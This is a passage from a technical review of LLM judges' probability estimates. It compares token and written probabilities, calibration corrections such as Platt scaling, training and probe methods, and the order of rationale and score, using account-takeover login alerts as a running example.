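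The expected scores correlated slightly better with expert assessments than did the ratings from an ordinary prompt that let the model discuss the article first. They were the best method in 24 of 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles. The written percentages did much worse. The comparison is indirect because the UK assessors had destroyed the scores of individual articles, so Thelwall and Yang had to use departmental averages.

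More than half of the percentage tables were identical, with chances of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% for the four ratings. When the model directly rated the articles that had received this table, it gave over 90% of them 3*, although the table listed only a 40% chance of that rating. Almost every table listed a 10% chance of 1*, which the model never awarded. The token probabilities, by contrast, came close to the distribution of ratings over repeated runs, though they varied somewhat. In five runs on one article, the probability of 3* ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

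This failure shows that a judge can fill a probability field with a stock answer that barely depends on the case. A single written probability might be more informative, since giving four percentages that add up to 100 may be harder than giving one.

Token probabilities can also do no better than chance. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B on records from 660 hospital patients. The models estimated how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure, a task closer to risk scoring than answering exam questions. The average AUROC was 0.499 for token probabilities and 0.509 for written ones, where 0.5 is chance.

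The token probabilities in that study always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the patient's condition, and Gao and colleagues do not explain why. A normalisation error like the one in the printed TrustJudge formula could narrow the range of scores, but it would leave the patients in roughly the same order, so it probably would not explain the poor AUROC.

A conventional statistical classifier trained on the same patients' data did better on all three conditions. When Gao and colleagues gave such a classifier the language models' internal representations of the records, it did nearly as well on sepsis as the one trained on the raw data. The internal representations therefore contained useful information that was missing from both the written and the token probabilities.

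Newer models can do better at such tasks. In Jang and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-120b's written probabilities had an AUROC of 0.766 for predicting deaths in MIMIC-III. The tasks and patients differ, so the gap cannot be attributed to the model alone. The evidence favours token probabilities when a model answers a short question directly, but a team should test both token and written probabilities on its own cases before choosing.

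### How masks and rationales distort a token probability

A mask that permits only "yes" and "no" discards the probability of every other answer, just as the mask in the earlier example hid "unclear". The formula for p(yes) does the same, even without a mask:

| | "Yes" | "No" | Other answers | p(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed alert | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Sparse alert | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

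If the service returns probabilities from before the mask is applied, storing the combined probability of "yes" and "no" alongside p(yes) would show the difference, since the combined probability is 0.95 in one case and 0.10 in the other.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) avoids the mask by running the finished record through the model again without constraints. It then takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer:

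c = exp[(1/N) × Σ log P(yᵢ)]

N is the number of tokens in the answer, and P(yᵢ) is the probability of each one, given everything before it. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, c is √0.36 = 0.60. This measures confidence in the answer as written, and it depends heavily on which tokens are included. Four-fifths of the tokens in that study's records belonged to the JSON syntax or a longer explanatory field. Adding eight tokens with a probability of 1 to this example would raise c from 0.60 to 0.90 without changing the answer.

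Writing a rationale before the verdict distorts the probability in a different way. When Jang and colleagues had the models reason before predicting death or survival, the token probabilities moved towards 0 or 1. Across all 3,228 patients, gpt-oss-120b never gave its chosen answer a probability below 0.9998. About 72% of its rationales, and 44% of Qwen3-14B's, ended by stating the predicted outcome, so the answer token mostly repeated what the model had just written.

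*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found the same effect in judges that could return "conflicting" as a verdict. Over 279 responses, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the judge failed to return "conflicting" when it should have, the error under study, that verdict was not among the 20 most probable tokens. The model may still have considered it earlier, since the judge had already settled on a verdict in its reasoning before the verdict field began.

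After a rationale R, the token probability answers a narrower question: how likely is "yes", given the alert x and this particular rationale? The probability for the alert alone is an average over all the rationales the model might write:

P(yes | x) = Σ P(R | x) × P(yes | x, R)

Suppose that in seven out of ten rationales a model concludes that someone stole the account, and then assigns "yes" a probability of 0.999. In the other three it concludes that nobody did, and assigns "yes" a probability of 0.001. The average is about 0.70, but any single record would show near certainty. Repeated sampling can recover the average but requires extra calls.

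Jang and colleagues instead trained a model to write the evidence for each outcome and then give a single outcome token, without stating a conclusion in between. This kept the token probabilities graded, but it requires being able to train the model. A team using a hosted model that reasons before it answers will usually have to choose between asking for a written probability and sampling the model repeatedly.

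## Whether stated probabilities match outcomes, and how they are corrected

Most calibration studies of LLMs test a model's confidence in its own answer or verdict, not its estimate of the chance of an event. A good result in these studies is therefore weak evidence that the same model can estimate the chance of an account takeover.

### Risk scores checked against census records

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested the risk probabilities of 17 models using data on 160,000 people from a US Census survey. They gave the models ten facts about each person and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Ten facts don't determine a person's income, so a good model should often give a probability far from both 0 and 1. Exam questions can't test this, because a model that knows the answer should be nearly certain.

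Cruz and colleagues obtained each probability in two ways, from the model's token probabilities for the two answer options and from a number the model wrote. They also used data from 1.5 million other people to train conventional classifiers, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

| Model | ECE, token → written | Brier score, token → written | AUROC, token → written |
|---|---|---|---|
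| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 → 0.05 | 0.24 → 0.16 | 0.85 → 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (instruction-tuned) | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.22 → 0.17 | 0.85 → 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B (instruction-tuned) | 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.27 → 0.23 | 0.86 → 0.84 |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

GPT-4o mini's token probabilities ranked people well by how likely they were to earn over $50,000, but taken at face value they were slightly less accurate than giving everyone the same probability. About 37% of the people earned that much, judging by the accuracy of a model that put everyone in that group. Giving everyone a probability of 0.37 would produce a Brier score of 0.37 × 0.63, or about 0.23, compared with the model's 0.24 (lower is better). The probabilities GPT-4o mini wrote in its answers were much better calibrated and ranked people almost as well.

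Written numbers had a lower ECE than token probabilities for eight of the nine instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions. For base models, which lack that training, there was no clear pattern in which method had the lower ECE. Token probabilities from base models clustered around 0.5, while those from instruction-tuned models moved towards 0 or 1 even when the facts left a lot of doubt. The base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 percentage points on average, and the instruction-tuned version was overconfident by 22. As described earlier, a token probability can differ from the risk itself.

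For each of the five census tasks in the study, at least one model was well calibrated, but no model was well calibrated on all five. A model that is well calibrated on income may therefore not be well calibrated on logins. Larger models ranked people better, but their probabilities were not reliably better calibrated.

An overall figure can also hide errors that affect particular groups. The instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 lower than those it gave Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. A login judge could make a similar error for employees in one country, and errors in opposite directions could cancel out in the overall figure.

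The Census records one outcome per person, and nobody knows the probability behind it, so a study like this can check calibration only over groups of people. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) is a benchmark of cases whose exact uncertainty is known, so researchers can check each probability separately. The models in the Census study date from 2024 or earlier, so its figures are a poor guide to current models, but its method is still right for a risk score.

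### Judges' confidence in their verdicts

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to choose the better of two answers and state their confidence. The 350 pairs came from JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong.

ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE. It equals that sum if the judge is overconfident at every confidence level.

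| Judge | Accuracy | ECE (percentage points) | Upper limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.9% | 57.0 | 84% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 95% |

Accuracy differs by 57 points between the best and worst of these judges, but the upper limits differ by only 12. Most of the judges seem to have reported similar confidence regardless of how well they did the task. Asking GPT-4o the same question ten times and counting its answers gave an ECE of 47.1 points, and using token probabilities gave 45.1, so neither method corrected the problem.

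Some of the accuracy figures are oddly low, though. Guessing between two answers should be right about half the time, but Mistral-Nemo was right only a fifth of the time. This may be because a judge had to choose the correct answer in both orders to get credit for a pair. If so, the study compared confidence in a single verdict with a stricter test of correctness, which would exaggerate the overconfidence.

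A second study suggests that such details matter. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports an ECE of 0.145 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on 620 JudgeBench pairs, while Tian and colleagues measured 0.474 for Llama 3.3 70B. The two teams used different prompts and somewhat different pairs, but a threefold gap between such similar models is a good reason not to quote either figure as a property of the model.

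The difficulty of the cases also has a large effect on calibration. Across six judges, Radharapu and colleagues found that the ECE of stated confidence was between 0.107 and 0.263 on JudgeBench but between 0.007 and 0.078 on RewardBench, an easier test. A judge that always states 90% confidence will look perfectly calibrated on any test where it is right 90% of the time. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) report the same pattern for ordinary questions in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

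Newer models can do considerably better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions on physical reasoning, mathematics, the exact wording of books, and facts that only someone who was there could know. The models returned JSON with an answer and their confidence in it, in a field called "probability". If this schema were copied for risk scoring, readers could mistake that field for the probability of harm.

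Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. This baseline is a misleading sign of calibration, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues use it as one. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% would be calibrated overall but score 0.21, worse than the baseline.

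A fairer comparison is with a model that always states its own average accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 69.4% of the time, so it would have scored 0.212 by stating that figure for every question. It actually scored 0.213, so varying its confidence from question to question gave it no net benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76.0% of the time and would have scored 0.182 the same way. Its actual score of 0.103 reflects an ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The test covered only models' confidence in their own answers to questions with fixed solutions, and did not ask them to judge another's work or predict an event.

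### What is known about the cause

Training models to follow instructions seems to be part of the cause. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of this instruction tuning from that of the chat format. They found that instruction tuning damages calibration and that the chat format makes this worse, because models are more confident in their own answers than in identical answers supplied by a user. In the Census study, however, instruction tuning made token probabilities worse but generally improved written ones.

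Another possibility is that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, draws this conclusion from an experiment in which models could decline to answer. If this is right, a judge's stated confidence mainly reflects how firmly it has settled on its verdict.

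Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict something, in this case the model's accuracy.

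Researchers had a model answer each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They then fitted a probe to predict this accuracy from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, although the prompt never mentioned confidence. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate itself.

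The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the accuracy probe's direction and the confidence probe's direction was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains usable information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating a confidence.

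A cosine near zero is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and many different sets of weights can predict about equally well. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared ten directions for accuracy with ten for confidence. The average angle between the two sets ranged from 76.0 to 79.6 degrees across layers, compared with about 79.1 for random sets. This makes their conclusion more convincing, at least for this model.

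Adding the confidence direction to the model's hidden state also raised the confidence it stated, and subtracting the direction lowered it. On mathematics questions, varying the amount added or subtracted moved Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence between 18% and 86%.

Miao and Ungar's further claim of "reasoning contamination" is less secure. When one prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, the directions for accuracy and confidence were partly opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they took their measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result may show that expecting to solve a problem changes the hidden state, but it can't show that written reasoning caused the change.

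The study covers small models answering questions with checkable answers. A hidden state may not also contain a good estimate of whether an account has been stolen, because that depends on facts about the world and not only on the model's own ability.

### A map fitted to labelled cases

The simplest correction leaves the judge alone and adjusts its numbers afterwards. An analyst collects cases with known outcomes and fits a map from the judge's score to a better probability. Two common maps work on the log-odds of the score s, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), and use the function σ to turn the result back into a probability:

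Temperature scaling: g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T)

Platt scaling: g(s) = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, T. Values above 1 pull every score towards 0.5, and values below 1 push every score away from it. (T is not the temperature that controls random sampling.) Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers, a and b, so it can also shift all the scores up or down.

Suppose an LLM judge scored 100 past login alerts at 0.80 and another 100 at 0.20, and investigators found 40 account takeovers in the first group and 5 in the second.

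| | Actual rate | Raw score | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 alerts | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.675 | 0.40 |
| Other 100 alerts | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | | 0.235 | 0.219 | 0.144 |

The best Platt map has a = 0.92 and b = −1.67. It corrects both groups exactly and turns a future score of 0.90 into about 0.58. Temperature scaling at its best value, T = 1.90, makes the second group's calibration worse. It can't move any score across 0.5, so it works poorly for a judge that overestimates a rare event, which is probably the usual situation in fraud and security work.

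Neither map changes the order of the alerts, so the AUROC stays at 0.75. If a judge gives a takeover and a harmless login the same score, their corrected scores will also be the same.

### Whether a fitted map transfers

A team may want to fit a map on one kind of case and use it on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this with thirteen judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summaries. Each judge wrote the probability that a given answer was correct, without giving a separate verdict. Because this probability is about the answer itself, it is closer to a risk probability than the confidence measured on JudgeBench is.

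The main test used eight small judges and 448 transfers from one task to another:

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on all other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 cases from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

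Correcting the scores with just 16 labelled cases from the new task gave the best result, lowering the average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.243. Answering 0.5 every time would give 0.25, so most of the improvement must have come from making extreme scores less extreme. These judges could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones (their average AUROC was 0.611), and remapping their scores could not fix this.

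Reusing a Platt map from another task was riskier for better judges. With four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, it made results worse in 55% of transfers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average Brier score from 0.232 to about 0.284, while a Platt map fitted on 16 cases from the new task improved it to about 0.180. This is only one strong model, but the result makes sense, since a correction designed for one set of errors can do more harm when the original scores are good.

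A change in the judge's accuracy is a poor predictor of whether a map will fail. Afrin and Shihab found only a weak correlation of 0.25 between the difference in accuracy and the effect of a Platt map, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. When a different model wrote the answers, the correlation fell to 0.09. They also proved that the same map can be perfectly calibrated on one new task and wrong by 50 percentage points on another, even when both tasks show the same difference in accuracy.

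A better Brier score does not guarantee better decisions either. In a system that accepted answers scoring at least 0.5, a Platt map fitted on other tasks pushed many scores below the threshold. The share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average decision loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728. A team that installs a map therefore needs to recheck every threshold that uses the old scores.

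Afrin and Shihab had only 40 cases per task and measured each transfer on 24 of them, so the averages are much more reliable than any single result. Sixteen cases would also be far too few for most risk queues. If 2% of alerts are takeovers, a random sample of 16 has a 72% chance of containing none.

### Training the model to state better numbers

A developer who has access to the model's parameters can train it to write better probabilities. The training needs a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but it applies to a number, and an LLM produces a distribution over tokens.

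Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, solve this by averaging the Brier score over every confidence the model might write:

Loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/N)²

Here qᵢ is the model's probability of writing the value i on a scale from 0 to N, and y is 1 if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is η, the expected loss from writing i is (i/N − η)² + η(1 − η). The second term doesn't depend on i, so the model minimizes its expected loss by putting all the probability on the i for which i/N is closest to η. If η is 0.30, writing 90% has an expected loss of 0.57 and writing 30% has one of 0.21. The method needs only right or wrong labels, without a target confidence for each question.

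Li and colleagues trained three models on one set of questions and tested them on four others. Average ECE on those four sets fell from 0.226 to 0.125 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.380 to 0.210 for Ministral 8B, and from 0.315 to 0.254 for Qwen2.5 7B. These gains are useful, but Qwen2.5 7B's confidence was still off by about 25 percentage points on average. A team could use the same loss for risk by defining y as whether a takeover occurred, though the published results cover only confidence in answers.

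Training with a proper scoring rule can still fail in practice. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with a reward that included the negative Brier score of its stated confidence. ECE fell during training because the model learned to lower its confidence overall, but AUROC did not rise because the model did not learn which answers were more likely to be wrong.

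They trace the problem to the values the model wrote before training, fewer than 5% of which were below 0.5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the score behind each possible value by an amount proportional to how often the model writes it:

Adjustment for value i = πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

πᵢ is the probability of writing the value, uᵢ is its expected reward, and J is the average reward. If the model writes 30% only once in a thousand responses, the adjustment towards it is tiny, even when 30% is exactly right. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

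To correct this, Wang and colleagues first show the model a balanced range of confidence values. Each target value is the average of the share of 50 attempts at the question that were right and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 attempts were right, correct responses get a target of 0.70 and wrong ones 0.20. The researchers report that this improved both calibration and discrimination with five reinforcement-learning methods.

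Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found the same weakness in a smaller, preregistered experiment. He trained Gemma 3 4B to state the share of ten attempts that were right, using only questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly all the targets were high. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points.

After seeing the result, Cacioli retrained the model with the failed questions put back. AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model now almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, so the two values were too extreme by about 17 and 18 points. Its accuracy was also still 7.5 points below the original. A fitted map could correct the two values, but the output would still have only two useful levels.

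### Reading confidence from internal states

A probe can estimate a judge's confidence without using its stated probability. Radharapu and colleagues trained linear probes with the Brier score to predict whether a judge's verdict was right from the hidden state at the last token of its response. They used about 23,000 comparisons with known answers. Running a trained probe adds almost nothing to the judge's computation, while repeated sampling took about ten times as much computation.

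| ECE | JudgeBench: stated confidence | JudgeBench: probe | RewardBench: stated confidence | RewardBench: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.106 |

The probes were not trained on either test. They did better than stated confidence on the hard test and worse on the easy one. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative and argue that this is desirable where false alarms do serious harm. That may be true, but the probes also failed to transfer, because they were too conservative on cases easier than their training data. A risk team would have to check for the same error whenever the mix of alerts changed.

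Miao and Ungar used a probe to estimate the model's accuracy on each question, then steered the model's hidden state so that its written confidence would match the estimate. On mathematics questions, ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B. The procedure needs a separate confidence call, and the published figures average 50 such calls per question. If the probe's estimate is good, storing it in the record would be much simpler than steering the model to write it.

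Probes and steering require access to hidden states, which hosted models generally don't provide. For a team using a commercial model, the practical choice is to correct the stated probabilities with a map fitted on the team's own labelled cases.

### Estimates that no outcome can check

All these corrections require known outcomes, which some risk estimates lack. In quantitative models of AI misuse, for example, an analyst divides a scenario, such as a criminal group using AI to attack a hospital, into steps and estimates the chance of success at each one. An LLM can supply those estimates in seconds, but the full scenario may never have happened.

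Errors also multiply along the chain. If each of five steps has a true chance of 0.50 and the LLM puts each at 0.75, the true chance that all five succeed is 0.50⁵, or about 3%. The LLM's estimate is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, which is nearly eight times too high. Where a step has a measurable counterpart, such as the share of employees who click on a phishing link, the analyst can at least test the LLM on that step.

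When outcome data is unavailable, researchers often compare judges with one another, as Wang and colleagues at Visa did with merchant risk. Comparison can identify an unusual judge or unclear instructions, but it can't establish calibration, because judges can share an error. LLMs are trained on much of the same text, so they may all overstate the risk of casinos, for example.

Suppose each judge's error consists of a shared part b and an independent part with standard deviation v. The average squared error of the mean of n judges is:

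b² + v² / n

Disagreement among the judges shows only how much their individual errors vary, not how large their shared error is. If five judges all overestimate a 20% risk by 30 percentage points, with individual differences of about 5 points, their estimates will cluster around 50%. Adding more judges will make the average steadier but leave it about 30 points too high. Comparing the LLMs with human experts has the same limitation if nobody has checked the experts' own estimates against outcomes.

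Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that a method using only the cases and judge scores cannot guarantee accurate probabilities. Their proof compares two worlds with identical cases and scores, where the event happens 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The method must return the same probability in both, so it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them. This holds for any number of judges, however closely their scores agree.

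A risk level like those in the Visa study cannot be checked for calibration until someone decides what probability it represents. Outcomes such as disputed payments and confirmed fraud eventually become known, so a payment company could count how often they occur at each level.

Even login alerts have known outcomes only if somebody investigates them. If analysts open only alerts scored above 0.50, takeovers with lower scores go undetected, and any calibration map fitted to the investigated cases will be unreliable for the rest of the queue. Investigating a random sample of the low-scored alerts would provide the missing outcomes, but at a 2% takeover rate, finding 20 takeovers would take about 1,000 investigations.

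## Whether the rationale comes before or after the score

The order of the fields in the record can change a judge's scores, whereas a fitted map corrects them after they are written. An LLM writes from left to right and does not go back to change the score, so a rationale can influence the score only if it comes first. A rationale that comes later can only be written to fit the score.

### Both orders on the login alert

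The login record shown earlier puts the rationale last. The judge writes "high", then 0.80, and only then gives a reason. This version reverses the order:

```
{
  "rationale": "Login from a new country on an unrecognised device, after four failed password attempts.",
  "risk_level": "high",
  "probability": 0.80
}
```

The two records contain the same values, but running the judge again with each order can produce different ones. Suppose the judge starts the second version with "A new phone and a new country could mean travel, and the failed attempts a mistyped password." The model continues from that sentence, so it may well write "medium" and 0.40 next. In the original order, the judge would already have written 0.80 and would probably choose facts that support it.

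The order also affects how mistakes spread. If the judge writes "forty failed attempts" instead of four, the analyst reads a false reason in either order, but the written error can raise the score only when the rationale comes first. Similarly, whichever comes first, the level or the probability, can influence the other. A judge that has just written "high" is unlikely to follow it with 0.45, even if it would have chosen 0.45 had the probability come first.

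For an alert x, a score s and a rationale r, the probability of a whole record is:

Rationale first: P(r | x) × P(s | x, r)

Score first: P(s | x) × P(r | x, s)

If both products came from the same joint distribution over scores and rationales, they would be equal, and moving the rationale would not change how often each score appeared. An LLM's probabilities are not guaranteed to be consistent in this way, so the average score can shift when a developer swaps the two fields.

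Whether writing the rationale first helps depends on how good the rationales are. Suppose a judge picks the right level 70% of the time when it answers immediately. After a sound rationale it is right 90% of the time, and after a flawed one 30%. If a share q of its rationales are sound, putting the rationale first pays off when:

0.90q + 0.30(1 − q) > 0.70, or q > 2/3

With these invented figures, a judge improves from 70% to 78% if its rationales are sound 80% of the time, but falls to 60% if they are sound half the time.

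### Experiments that move the rationale

Two studies from 2024 favoured putting the reasons first, or at least showed that order matters. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 25 sets of dialogues ten times each. Scores were generally higher when the reasons came first. With JSON output, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 5.34 with the reasons first and 3.26 with the score first, although the reasons were similar. A later GPT-4 version did not follow the pattern. A higher average is not necessarily more accurate, but with a shift this large, a fixed threshold set for one order would not be valid for the other.

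*Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) compared putting the analysis before the rating with putting it after, using several performance measures. Putting the analysis first gave better results on 85% of them. When the rating came first, it did not always match the reasons that followed.

More recent results suggest the opposite. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested three formats: an explanation followed by a verdict, a verdict followed by an explanation, and a verdict alone. The judge read an answer to a medical or scientific question and gave a true-or-false verdict on whether it met one criterion. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, and two small models wrote the answers. This gave eight combinations of judge, answering model and subject.

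Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight. It made the judges more lenient, so they correctly passed more of the criteria that an answer met but also wrongly passed more that it didn't meet. The reference labels were the majority vote of three larger LLMs, so "accuracy" means agreement with those models, and people might have judged differently.

Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts as rewards to train the answering models, then measured the quality of the trained models' answers on a scale where 1 is the best score. Verdict first had the best result, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 comparisons. Averaging the published scores for each judge shows where the advantage came from:

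| Judge used in training | Explanation, then verdict | Verdict only | Verdict, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.341 | 0.349 | 0.359 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.352 | 0.350 | 0.353 |

Order made almost no difference with the stronger judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weaker judge may write an inaccurate explanation and then give a verdict that matches it, which fits the arithmetic above.

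The table also gives a reason to be cautious about this explanation. A judge that gives only a verdict and a judge that explains its verdict afterwards have both written nothing about the case when they decide, yet the second format scored 0.010 higher with Qwen2.5-3B. That difference must come from the wording of the prompts or from chance in training. It is more than half the size of the 0.018 gap between the two orders, and the same causes could account for some of that gap. The prompts for the two orders did differ in more than order, since only the verdict-first version asked for a "brief" justification.

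In a follow-up with a larger answering model, Zhang and colleagues report that putting the verdict before the explanation did better than the reverse in three of four tests. However, it did slightly worse on average, because two of the wins were by less than half a percentage point and the third was by about one, while the loss was 3.5 points.

The other recent result in favour of scoring first is a remark in an appendix to *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), which studied ways of making a model write about a topic or avoid toxic language. The judge, OLMo2-32B, rated short texts from 0 to 2 for qualities such as fluency and whether the topic was present. The prompts the researchers adapted asked for an explanation before the rating. They found that the judge agreed better with human ratings when it gave the rating first,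 and that this order cut the necessary output from about 150 tokens to 10.

They give no agreement figure for the original order, so the size of the improvement is unknown. For the order they chose, they measured agreement on 1,200 texts using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises larger disagreements more. Agreement was 0.78 for the presence of the topic, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. The researchers did the human rating themselves, though they did not know which method had produced each text.

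### An experiment that removes it

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), thirteen models compared pairs of answers to 650 questions, first with an explanation before the verdict and then with a verdict alone. This is close to a test of order, because a judge that explains its verdict afterwards also decides without having written an explanation.

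Each question had six answers, which make 15 pairs, and the judge compared every pair in both orders. The instability score is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts differed. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and were much closer in quality.

| Judge | Easy pairs: with explanation → without | Hard pairs: with explanation → without |
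|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% → 8.2% | 25.0% → 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% → 14.2% | 39.6% → 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% → 12.9% | 46.7% → 34.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% → 15.2% | 50.2% → 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% → 18.0% | 41.3% → 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% → 36.4% | 57.3% → 62.5% |
| Average of all 13 | 14.7% → 16.6% | 41.3% → 43.6% |

Without the explanation, ten of the thirteen judges became less stable on the easy pairs, but only seven did on the hard ones. Three judges did better on the easy pairs without it, so Feng and colleagues go too far in calling explicit reasoning a "necessary sanity check" for clear-cut comparisons. They also argue that weak models need the explanation on hard pairs while top models don't. GPT-4o mini is a counterexample, because it was one of the least stable judges in the study and its instability on hard pairs fell by 8.5 points without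 the explanation.

A judge can be stable without being accurate. For example, a judge that called every pair a tie would have an instability of zero. Across the thirteen models, the more stable judges tended to make fewer errors against known answers, but this does not establish that a prompt that makes a given judge more stable will also make it more accurate.

### What could reconcile the results

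Some of the conflict arises because the studies measure consistency differently. Zhang and colleagues repeated the same call five times and got the most repeatable results from a verdict alone. A judge that writes an explanation first can take a different line of argument on each run, which would explain this result. Feng and colleagues instead swapped the order of the two answers. A judge that can't compare the answers in writing may favor whichever came first, and could do so on nearly every run. One format can therefore be better on the first measure and worse on the second.

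The difficulty of the task probably matters too. One reading is enough to tell whether a sentence is fluent or mentions a carrot, and an explanation adds opportunities for error without adding much information. Choosing between two long answers means comparing several points, and most judges did better on the easy pairs when they could write those points down. A login alert falls between the two, because an unrecognised device is easy to spot, but checking whether an employee had time to fly from one login location to the next takes a calculation.

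Agreement between the explanation and the verdict is a poor reason to prefer either order, because a good justification for a score is not evidence that the score is right. Using an LLM auditor, Zhang and colleagues found that the explanation supported the verdict more often when the verdict came first, in seven of eight combinations. The 2024 dialogue study found the reverse. Newer models may be better at justifying a verdict they have already given.

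Feng and colleagues also had the judge write its criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair of answers, so that it could write first without arguing a particular case. This reduced instability by 16.1%. A risk team could likewise have a model draft criteria for account takeover, then check them and put the same text in every prompt. The judge would then start each alert from the same criteria, whether the rationale or the score came first in the record.

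### Reasoning before the record begins

When a judge has a thinking mode, even a record with the score first may follow pages of hidden working, which can influence everything the judge writes afterwards:

1. The judge reads the login alert.
2. It reasons in a hidden trace, perhaps concluding that takeover is likely.
3. It writes "high" and 0.80.
4. It writes the 30-word rationale.

Moving the rationale to step 3 changes little if the judge has already settled on a score in its hidden trace. The visible output may not show whether it has. For example, a prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a study of judges with and without reasoning, requires a single digit from 0 to 9 and forbids any explanation. A judge without a hidden trace has to answer at once, while a reasoning judge can produce the same digit after a long analysis.

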